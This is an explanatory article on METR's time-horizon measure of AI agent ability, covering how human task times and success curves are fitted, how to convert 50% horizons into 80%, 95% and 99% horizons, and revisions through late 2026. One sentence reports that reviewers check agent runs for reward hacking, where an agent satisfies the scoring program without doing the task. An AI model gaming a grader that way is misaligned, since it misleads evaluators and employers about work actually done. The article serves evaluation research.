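# How reliable AI agents must be for paid work: time horizons at different success rates

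## What a time horizon measures and what its success rate means

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands, reading the results and trying again. Agents now do a good deal of paid work, much of it in software, and anyone who employs one needs to know roughly how large a job it can finish. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of task. METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

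A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR had noticed that agents seemed to fail more because they could not string together a long series of actions than because they lacked any single skill. The time a person needed also predicted agents' success well. The models of early 2025 completed almost all of the shortest tasks and far fewer of the long ones.

An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the agent's chance of success equals a stated rate. A horizon means little without that rate. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon formally using the agent's success curve, p(t), which is its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The horizon at success rate q is the t for which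 p(t) = q. Because the curve falls as tasks get longer, the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

### How METR obtains the figure

METR draws its tasks from three collections. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems in machine learning, and HCAST contains a wider range of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. SWAA contains much shorter software tasks, which METR needs to measure early models whose horizons are only seconds long. Each task has written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the result. The original suite had about 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228.

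METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally work from the same instructions as the agents. People typically make about four attempts at each task. METR sets the failed attempts aside and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours yield a human time of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. For 29 percent of the tasks in the newer suite, METR had no valid timing, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

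Human time is therefore a less precise measure than its units suggest. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it hires are new to each task, while someone already in the job knows the code and the background. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect and makes the figures too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as they vary from person to person, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

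The growth rate is more certain. Its usual measure is the doubling time, the period in which the best agents' time horizon doubles, and this changed by less than 10 percent in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense because an error that stretches every task by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate, though an error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

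The agents attempt the same tasks. METR runs each model in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns their results. Each model makes six independent runs at every task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time, and reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50 and 80 percent. This assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption and found that it holds reasonably well except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for agents than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute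 one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading agents' 50% horizons are already above that range, but their horizons at higher success rates are shorter and may still fall within it.

### Common misreadings

In a note on METR's website, one of the researchers behind the 2025 paper describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the agent runs unattended for five hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would write by trial and error.

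Agents pass some tasks well above their time horizon and fail others well below it, so the horizon is not the longest task an agent can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by another research group, describes it in roughly those terms. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated human times of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks that an agent always passes, never passes or sometimes passes.

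A series of short tasks also does not count as one long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. For METR, a task of many hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours can't be relied on to do every paid job shorter than five hours. It fails about half the time on five-hour tasks, and it still fails on some shorter ones. According to the note on METR's website, some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. The note also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent that needs human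 help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program grades them, whereas most jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and results that no program can score. Horizons also differ between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

### Why the headline figure uses 50 percent

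METR's method uses item-response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with exams. The theory places a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. By the usual convention, the two are equal when the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The 50% horizon, which is the midpoint of the success curve, applies this convention to agents and uses hours of human work as the scale.

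The middle is also the easiest part of the curve to measure. Suppose an agent attempts twenty tasks of similar length six times each, for 120 runs. If its true success rate is 50 percent, it will fail about sixty runs, and a slightly better or worse agent will produce a visibly different count. If its true rate is 99 percent, it will fail only about one, which is hardly enough to tell 99 percent from 97. Faulty tasks also distort results more at the top. If a design mistake makes one task in twenty impossible, an agent that would otherwise pass half the tasks scores 47.5 percent, and its 50% horizon barely moves. But an agent that would otherwise pass 99 percent scores about 94 percent and appears to miss the 99 percent mark. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and broken tasks and choices of method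 would sway the result.

These reasons all concern measurement and have no bearing on what an employer would accept. A contractor who delivered usable work half the time would soon lose the contract, unless the client could check the work and have it redone at very little cost.

METR publishes an 80% horizon beside the 50% one. A note on its website describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check", meaning a way to see whether the trend holds at a different success threshold. The trend does hold, since horizons at the two success rates have grown very similarly. But METR reads both off the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement of how an agent behaves when it is doing well. It also did not begin as a standard for dependable work, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time still fails at one task in five.

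### Horizons and doubling times in late 2026

Agents have improved faster than METR has lengthened its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR tried to catch up with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. But in May 2026 it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. On the same day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last model to appear on that version of the chart.

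Time horizon estimates for the newest models are very uncertain. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, on the original suite, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For earlier models, the interval extended by a factor of about two in each direction. METR computes these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random and refitting the curve, so their width reflects how much the estimate depends on which hard tasks are in the suite. A researcher wrote in a note on METR's website that they had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, Cotra gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Both estimates are too imprecise for an employer to plan around, but together they leave little doubt that time horizons are getting longer.

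On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger revision of its task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The revision adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives no error range, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates rather than measured times, so "about a week" is best read as an order of magnitude.

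Faisal estimates that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. METR's original estimate was seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. In 2025, METR had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the Time Horizon 1.1 data as confirming the faster pace.

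Progress looks different on work that calls for judgment. In one of the new exercises, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers might use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few exercises of this sort to establish a trend yet.

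A further difficulty with horizons of a week or more is that long tasks may not be long in the same sense as short ones. Cotra points out that several people could not usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, while a month-long software project divides fairly well into parts, and a project of several years should nearly always be divided. If this held in the extreme, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months of work.

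To the extent that a long job can be split into parts, the agent's reliability on each part matters more than the length of the whole job. An agent that gets each of twenty independent parts right 95 percent of the time gets all twenty right only about 36 percent of the time, and someone has to find the faulty parts. An employer who reads that an agent has a 50% horizon of a week therefore still needs to know how long its horizon is at the success rate the job requires, what that rate is given what errors and checking cost, and, if today's agents fall short, when agents will be good enough.

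## Converting a 50 percent horizon into an 80 percent horizon

Converting a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon requires the slope, which describes how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a slope for every agent it tests. Where it has published both horizons, anyone can calculate the slope from them. For an agent with only a 50% horizon, we have to estimate the slope from other agents, so the resulting 80% horizon is a rougher estimate.

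### The formula

METR's success curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon in the same units, and β (beta) is the slope, a positive number. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 whatever the slope, so p is one half.

To find the horizon at another success rate, solve the equation for t. Turning both sides upside down gives 1/p = 1 + (t/h)^β, and so (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1. Raising both sides to the power 1/β and multiplying by h then gives

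t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The statistician Alexander Barry gives the same formula in a March 2026 METR note on METR's modelling assumptions. When the success rate p is 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 50 percent horizon, h, is therefore 4^(1/β) times as long.

The odds of failure, 1/p − 1, are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 1 to 4 at the 80% horizon. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies these odds by 2^β. If the slope β is 1, the odds are proportional to length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is smaller, the odds change less with length, so the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is 5.7 times the 80% horizon when β is 0.8, about 10 times when β is 0.6, and 16 times when β is 0.5. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon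 is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Someone who has both horizons can run the formula backwards:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Slopes from different papers need some care. Nguyen and Fithian, for instance, define the slope per doubling of human time, which makes it smaller by a factor of 0.69. A slope of that kind has to be divided by 0.69 before it goes into the formulas above.

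### GPT-5 and its successors

In August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR has since changed both its tasks and its fitting method, so these figures are out of date, but they still work as an example. The ratio of the two horizons is 137/25, or 5.48, so β is ln 4/ln 5.48 = 1.386/1.701, or 0.815. Converting the 50% horizon back into the 80% horizon uses the factor (1/4)^(1/0.815), or 0.182, and 0.182 × 137 minutes is 25 minutes.

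The same two numbers determine the rest of the curve. For a one-hour task, (60/137)^0.815 is 0.51, so GPT-5's predicted success rate is 1/1.51, or 66 percent. For a four-hour task, it is 39 percent. The predicted rate falls slowly over a wide range of task lengths, so someone who gave GPT-5 only half-hour tasks could still expect about one failure in five.

The newest model on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 chart is the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, but METR says only that its 50% horizon is likely at least 16 hours. If so, the ratio of the two horizons is at least 5.2 (16 divided by 3.1), and the slope is at most 0.84. If the true 50% horizon were 30 hours, the ratio would be nearly 10 and the slope about 0.6.

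The most recent proper repeat of the GPT-5 example comes from a month or two earlier, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 54 minutes, which gives a ratio of 6.3 and a slope of 0.75. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 50% horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, which gives a ratio of 3.9 and a slope of 1.02. The two models have almost the same 50% horizon, but at 80% Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to handle tasks two-thirds longer than GPT-5.4 does.

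### How much the ratio varies

The table gives METR's estimates on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite and the ratios and slopes calculated from them. METR corrected its fitting method on 3 March 2026, and the third column shows which method produced each estimate. Ratios for the 2024 models are approximate because METR's figures for them round to a few minutes.

| Model | Year | Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope (β) |
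|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | original | 6 min | 57 s | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| o1 | 2024 | original | 38 min | 6 min | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | original | 1 h | 10 min | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| o3 | 2025 | original | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | original | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | original | 3 h 57 min | 43 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
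| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | original | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | original | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | original | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | original | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | corrected | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | corrected | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 | 0.75 |
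| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | corrected | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 | 1.02 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | corrected | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 | at most 0.84 |

For most of these models, the 50% horizon is five to eight times the 80% horizon. The ratio also depends on the tasks. When METR measured GPT-5 on the larger suite instead of the original, its 50% horizon rose by more than half, but its 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 32. The ratio therefore went from 5.5 to 6.7, although the model had not changed. This means a 50% horizon from one suite can't be combined with an 80% horizon from another.

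### The February 2026 divergence and the March correction

In February 2026, several commentators noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons seemed to have stopped growing at the same rate. Between o3 (April 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), METR's 50% estimate for the leading model grew about sevenfold, while its 80% estimate grew only 2.6-fold. If this difference was real, it mattered a good deal for paid work, because it meant that agents' ability to finish long tasks some of the time was improving much faster than their reliability on shorter ones.

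Part of the gap came from a mistake in how METR fitted the curves. Fitting such a curve normally means choosing the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR's software also subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope. Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but as METR explains in its March note, this one made every curve slightly too shallow. That spread the horizons apart, raising the 50% horizon for strong models and lowering the 80% horizon for nearly all models. The correction made the penalty too small to matter.

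The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to just under 12 hours, while its 80% horizon rose by seven minutes, so the ratio between the two fell from 13.8 to 10.3. The corrected 50% horizons of Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex are about 4.9, 5.9 and 5.8 hours, which brings their ratios down to 7.4 or less. Older models' ratios also fell, because the correction changed their 80% horizons by a larger proportion than those of recent models. Opus 4.6's ratio was still unusually high.

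The correction alone doesn't remove the divergence, but later models provide stronger evidence against it. GPT-5.4's ratio is back at 6.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest ratio in the table. In the roughly one year from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew nearly eightfold and the 50% horizon at least eightfold. That looks much more like two horizons rising together than like the February picture, although Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is uncertain enough that there could still be a gap. Otherwise, the remaining divergence comes mostly from one model, and there are good reasons to distrust that model's slope.

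### Why the 80% horizon is the weaker estimate

METR's curve describes an agent's whole record with the same two numbers, h and β, so a change at one end of the curve also changes the other end. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.8, which gives an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. A new version does exactly as well on short tasks but also solves some long ones that the old version failed. The best-fitting curve now falls more gently, with, say, a 50% horizon of 6 hours and a slope of 0.6. The 80% horizon drops to 36 minutes, even though the agent has improved. METR warns of this effect in its earlier note on the limits of time horizons.

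Failures on very easy tasks cause the same problem. A steep curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a task of a few minutes, but agents sometimes do. The fitting procedure's penalty for a failure is logarithmic, so it is ten times as large when the curve gave that failure a probability of one in a thousand as when it gave even odds. A few failures on trivial tasks are therefore enough to produce a shallower curve, which misstates the results for tasks of an hour or two.

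Barry measured this effect on Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitting the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. This brought the ratio between them below 5, so a few failures on easy tasks explain most of Opus 4.6's unusual position in the table.

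METR's note also compares about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. One caps the success rate at 99.5 percent, to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Others use curves with thicker tails, minimise squared errors, or average the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100 percent. If METR's standard curve is wrong, it therefore probably underestimates the 80% horizon and overestimates the 50% one.

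Errors in the human times also tend to make measured 80 percent horizons too short. Barry estimates that 80 percent of human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. If a two-hour task is mislabelled as taking 30 minutes, the agent's failures on it lower its measured success rate on 30-minute tasks, which should be high. Barry estimated the size of the effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The result suggests that 80 percent horizons should be perhaps 20 percent longer, though anything from no change to 50 percent longer is possible.

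However, most recent models' 80% horizons got shorter when Barry left out the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Barry suspects the horizons changed mainly because a small number of tasks can strongly affect the result.

The most useful finding for anyone doing a conversion is that Barry got the best predictions from a curve that gave every model the same slope. Each test left out one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the omitted family. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the variation in the table is therefore likely to be estimation error.

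If all agents' curves share the same slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every agent. With a shared slope and the adjustment for errors in human times, Opus 4.6's estimated horizons are 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.2. Three other curves with the same adjustment give ratios from 5.0 to 6.0. METR's published figures for this model have a ratio of 10.3, so changing the curve and adjusting the human times cuts the ratio nearly in half.

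### Which tasks the 80 percent refers to

Tasks that take people the same time are not equally hard for agents, so "80 percent" can mean two things. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates a typical reading from a marginal one. On the typical reading, the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for its length. On the marginal reading, it succeeds 80% of the time across all tasks of that length, including the unusually hard ones.

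The marginal 80 percent horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks of the same length and has 4 to 1 odds of success on the one of medium difficulty, which is a success rate of 80 percent. If its odds are eight times better on the easy task and eight times worse on the hard one, its success rates on those are 97 and 33 percent, and the average across all three is 70 percent. At the 50 percent horizon, the same three tasks would have success rates of 89, 50 and 11 percent, which average 50 percent. The two readings therefore give the same 50 percent horizon but different horizons at higher success rates.

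Moss fitted a model that estimates each task's difficulty as well as each agent's ability, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than a minute.

An employer who hands over whatever work comes up needs the marginal figure, so Moss's choice of definition is sound. The size of the correction is more doubtful. METR's researchers replied that their curve uses every attempt at every task of a given length, so its shallow slope already reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss accepted that it had been a mistake to describe METR's figure as the typical one. Barry had also built a model that averages over hard and easy tasks, and it produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.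 He guessed that Moss's horizons were so much shorter because many human times are only estimates, and Moss's model counts the errors in them as real differences in difficulty. Those errors are large, so this explanation is plausible, and a tenfold cut is probably too severe. But two careful analyses of much the same data, using the same definition, differed by more than a factor of ten, which suggests that the data constrain the 80% horizon only weakly.

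*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gets a smaller ratio with a different method. It infers how hard tasks are from which models solve them, using METR's tasks and four other benchmarks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and office work. It then uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours, with each extra unit of difficulty corresponding to about 2.26 times as much human time. Each task also has a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For a model's chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%, the task must be easier by ln 4 divided by its discrimination. With a discrimination of 1, that is 1.39 units of difficulty, or a factor of 2.26^1.39 ≈ 3.1 in human time, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon.

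Liu and colleagues find that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. An 80% horizon calculated this way doubles at the same rate, because discrimination is a property of the task and doesn't change as models improve. This supports METR's view that the two horizons grow in parallel, though the result follows largely from how the method works.

For most employers, the ratio of three understates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Liu and colleagues reduce each model's repeated attempts at a METR task to a single result and count the task as solved if at least half the attempts succeeded, so a model that passes three of six attempts gets the same mark as one that passes all six. Their 80% is therefore closer to the chance that a model succeeds on at least half its attempts than to the chance that it succeeds on a single attempt. The conversion into hours also uses the average human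 time at each level of difficulty, which makes the result a typical horizon in Moss's sense. Both choices bring the 80% horizon closer to the 50% one.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the conversions so far assume that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve shape to all 26 AI models in METR's data and found that the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the assumption fails in that range.

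This makes an 80 percent horizon inside that range hard to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds on 82 percent of 2-minute tasks and 78 percent of 30-minute tasks. Its 80 percent horizon might be about 8 minutes. If a new version succeeds three percentage points more often at every length, its 80 percent horizon would be over 30 minutes, about four times as long, but an employer would hardly notice the difference between the two agents. A small error in the measured success rates would change the horizon just as much.

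In METR's table, the 80% horizons of o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 all fall in the flat stretch, and GPT-5's is only just above it. The leading 80% horizon rose from 6 minutes to about half an hour between late 2024 and August 2025, but because of the flat stretch, this rise probably exaggerates how much more dependable agents became. The leading models of 2026 have 80% horizons of about 50 minutes to 3 hours, where difficulty again rises steadily with length. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's, so the flat stretch has little effect on a conversion to 80 percent, though it matters again at higher success rates.

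The flexible curves also predicted agents' results better than the standard curve on tasks not used for fitting. They did better too on a test limited to success rates between 75% and 85%, which checks the 80% horizon directly. Most of the improvement came from models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For individual models, the differences are usually too small to distinguish from chance.

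### A procedure for converting

If METR has published an 80% horizon for the agent, that figure is preferable to a converted one. It should date from after 3 March 2026 and come from the same task suite as any 50% horizon beside it. A reasonable range is from the published value to twice that value, since the alternative curves mostly raise it. For GPT-5.4, that range is 54 minutes to about 1 hour 50 minutes.

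If only a 50% horizon is available, dividing it by 5.5 gives a central estimate of the 80% horizon, and dividing it by 10 and by 4 gives the low and high ends of the range. The 5.5 figure lies between the 5.2 implied by the shared slope and the ratio of about 6 that is common in the table. The divisors from 4 to 10 cover all the corrected ratios in the table, apart from tiny differences at either end. For example, METR estimated in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes. That converts to an 80% horizon of about 2 hours, with a range from 1 hour 10 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes. This range reflects only the uncertainty of the conversion. The 50% horizon has its own confidence interval, and the ends of that interval should be converted as well.

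In some cases it is better not to convert. A 50% horizon above 16 hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite is too uncertain to convert. The ratios above also may not hold for the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty need not keep rising with length in the same way on longer tasks. Dividing GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of one work week by 5.5 gives a little over seven hours, but nothing in the older data supports that figure. The same caution applies to work outside software, where the slope may be quite different. If the converted horizon falls between 2 and 30 minutes, it is better to report the agent's measured success rate on tasks of that length.

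## Estimating horizons at 95 or 99 percent

The logistic formula works at any success rate, so it also produces 95% and 99% horizons, which matter for work where one failure in five is too many. These figures are extrapolations. The 99% horizons of today's agents probably lie between several seconds and about ten minutes, and METR's suite has too few tasks that short to measure them. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. The two main alternatives to METR's curve come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

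### A constant hazard rate

In the simpler model, which Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of human time, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the success rate halves each time the task length increases by the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 25 percent of four-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of six-hour tasks.

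In symbols, with h again standing for the 50% horizon,

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Taking logarithms gives ln(1/p) = (t/h) × ln 2, so the horizon at success rate p is

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

At 80 percent, ln(1/p) is 0.223 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the 80% horizon is about 32 percent of the 50% horizon. The 95% horizon is 7.4 percent of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1.4 percent, or about a seventieth. Above 99 percent, each tenfold cut in the failure rate makes the horizon ten times shorter.

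Ord expects this pattern because he sees a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any of them fails the whole. The risk is the same however finely the task is divided, so a 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has only a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

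Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not compare the fits formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had originally measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The first is 25 percent of the second, whereas Ord's formula gives 32 percent. The curve fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the curve predicts about 6 percent success at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

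### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data in a blog post with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

where κ (kappa) sets its shape. If κ is 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard curve. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. With a κ of 0.7, for example, the hazard halves each time the agent gets ten times further into the task, so it is half as high at minute 100 as at minute 10.

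Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading AI models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord did not count the better fit as decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model.

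A falling hazard means that agents are better at long tasks than Ord had predicted and worse at short ones. An agent with GPT-5's original 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes would have a 9 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task under a constant hazard, and a 19 percent chance under a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.7. On one-minute tasks, the same agent would fail about once in 200 attempts under a constant hazard but about once in 45 under the Weibull curve, which makes it less suitable for employers who need dependable work on small jobs.

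The human κ of 0.37 shows how inaccurate such a curve can be for easy tasks. It implies that a person with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes has a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is absurd for a skilled worker. The mix of people in the data may partly explain this, since a few who struggle with an easy task would keep the pooled success rate below 99%. A mix of tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way.

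### The three curves compared

To find a horizon on the Weibull curve, raise Ord's ratio to the power 1/κ:

t = h × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/κ)

The table applies all three curves to a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The logistic column uses the slope of 0.815 calculated earlier for GPT-5.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic, β = 0.815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min | 137 min |
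| 60% | 101 min | 89 min | 83 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 27 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min | 9 min |
| 95% | 10 min | 3 min 19 s | 3 min 42 s |
| 99% | 2 min | 19 s | 29 s |
| 99.9% | 12 s | 0.7 s | 1.7 s |

The longest estimate is about a fifth longer than the shortest at 60 percent success, but six times as long at 99 percent. The gap grows because the horizon shrinks at different rates on each curve as the required success rate rises. At high success rates, cutting the failure rate to a tenth divides the horizon by 10 with a constant hazard, by 17 on the logistic curve and by 27 on the Weibull curve.

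The Weibull and logistic columns are fairly close only because these values of κ and β happen to give similar 80% horizons. Raising κ from 0.6 to 0.9, the span of Hamilton's range, lengthens the 80% horizon from 21 minutes to 39, but it lengthens the 99% horizon from 7 seconds to 74. The logistic curve is just as sensitive to its slope. Zhao refitted METR's original data for GPT-5 and got a slope of 1.11, which would lengthen the table's 99% horizon from 29 seconds to 2 minutes 11 seconds. Ord cites a Weibull 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic one, and comparing a κ of 0.6 with a slope of 1.11 gives a gap nearly that large.

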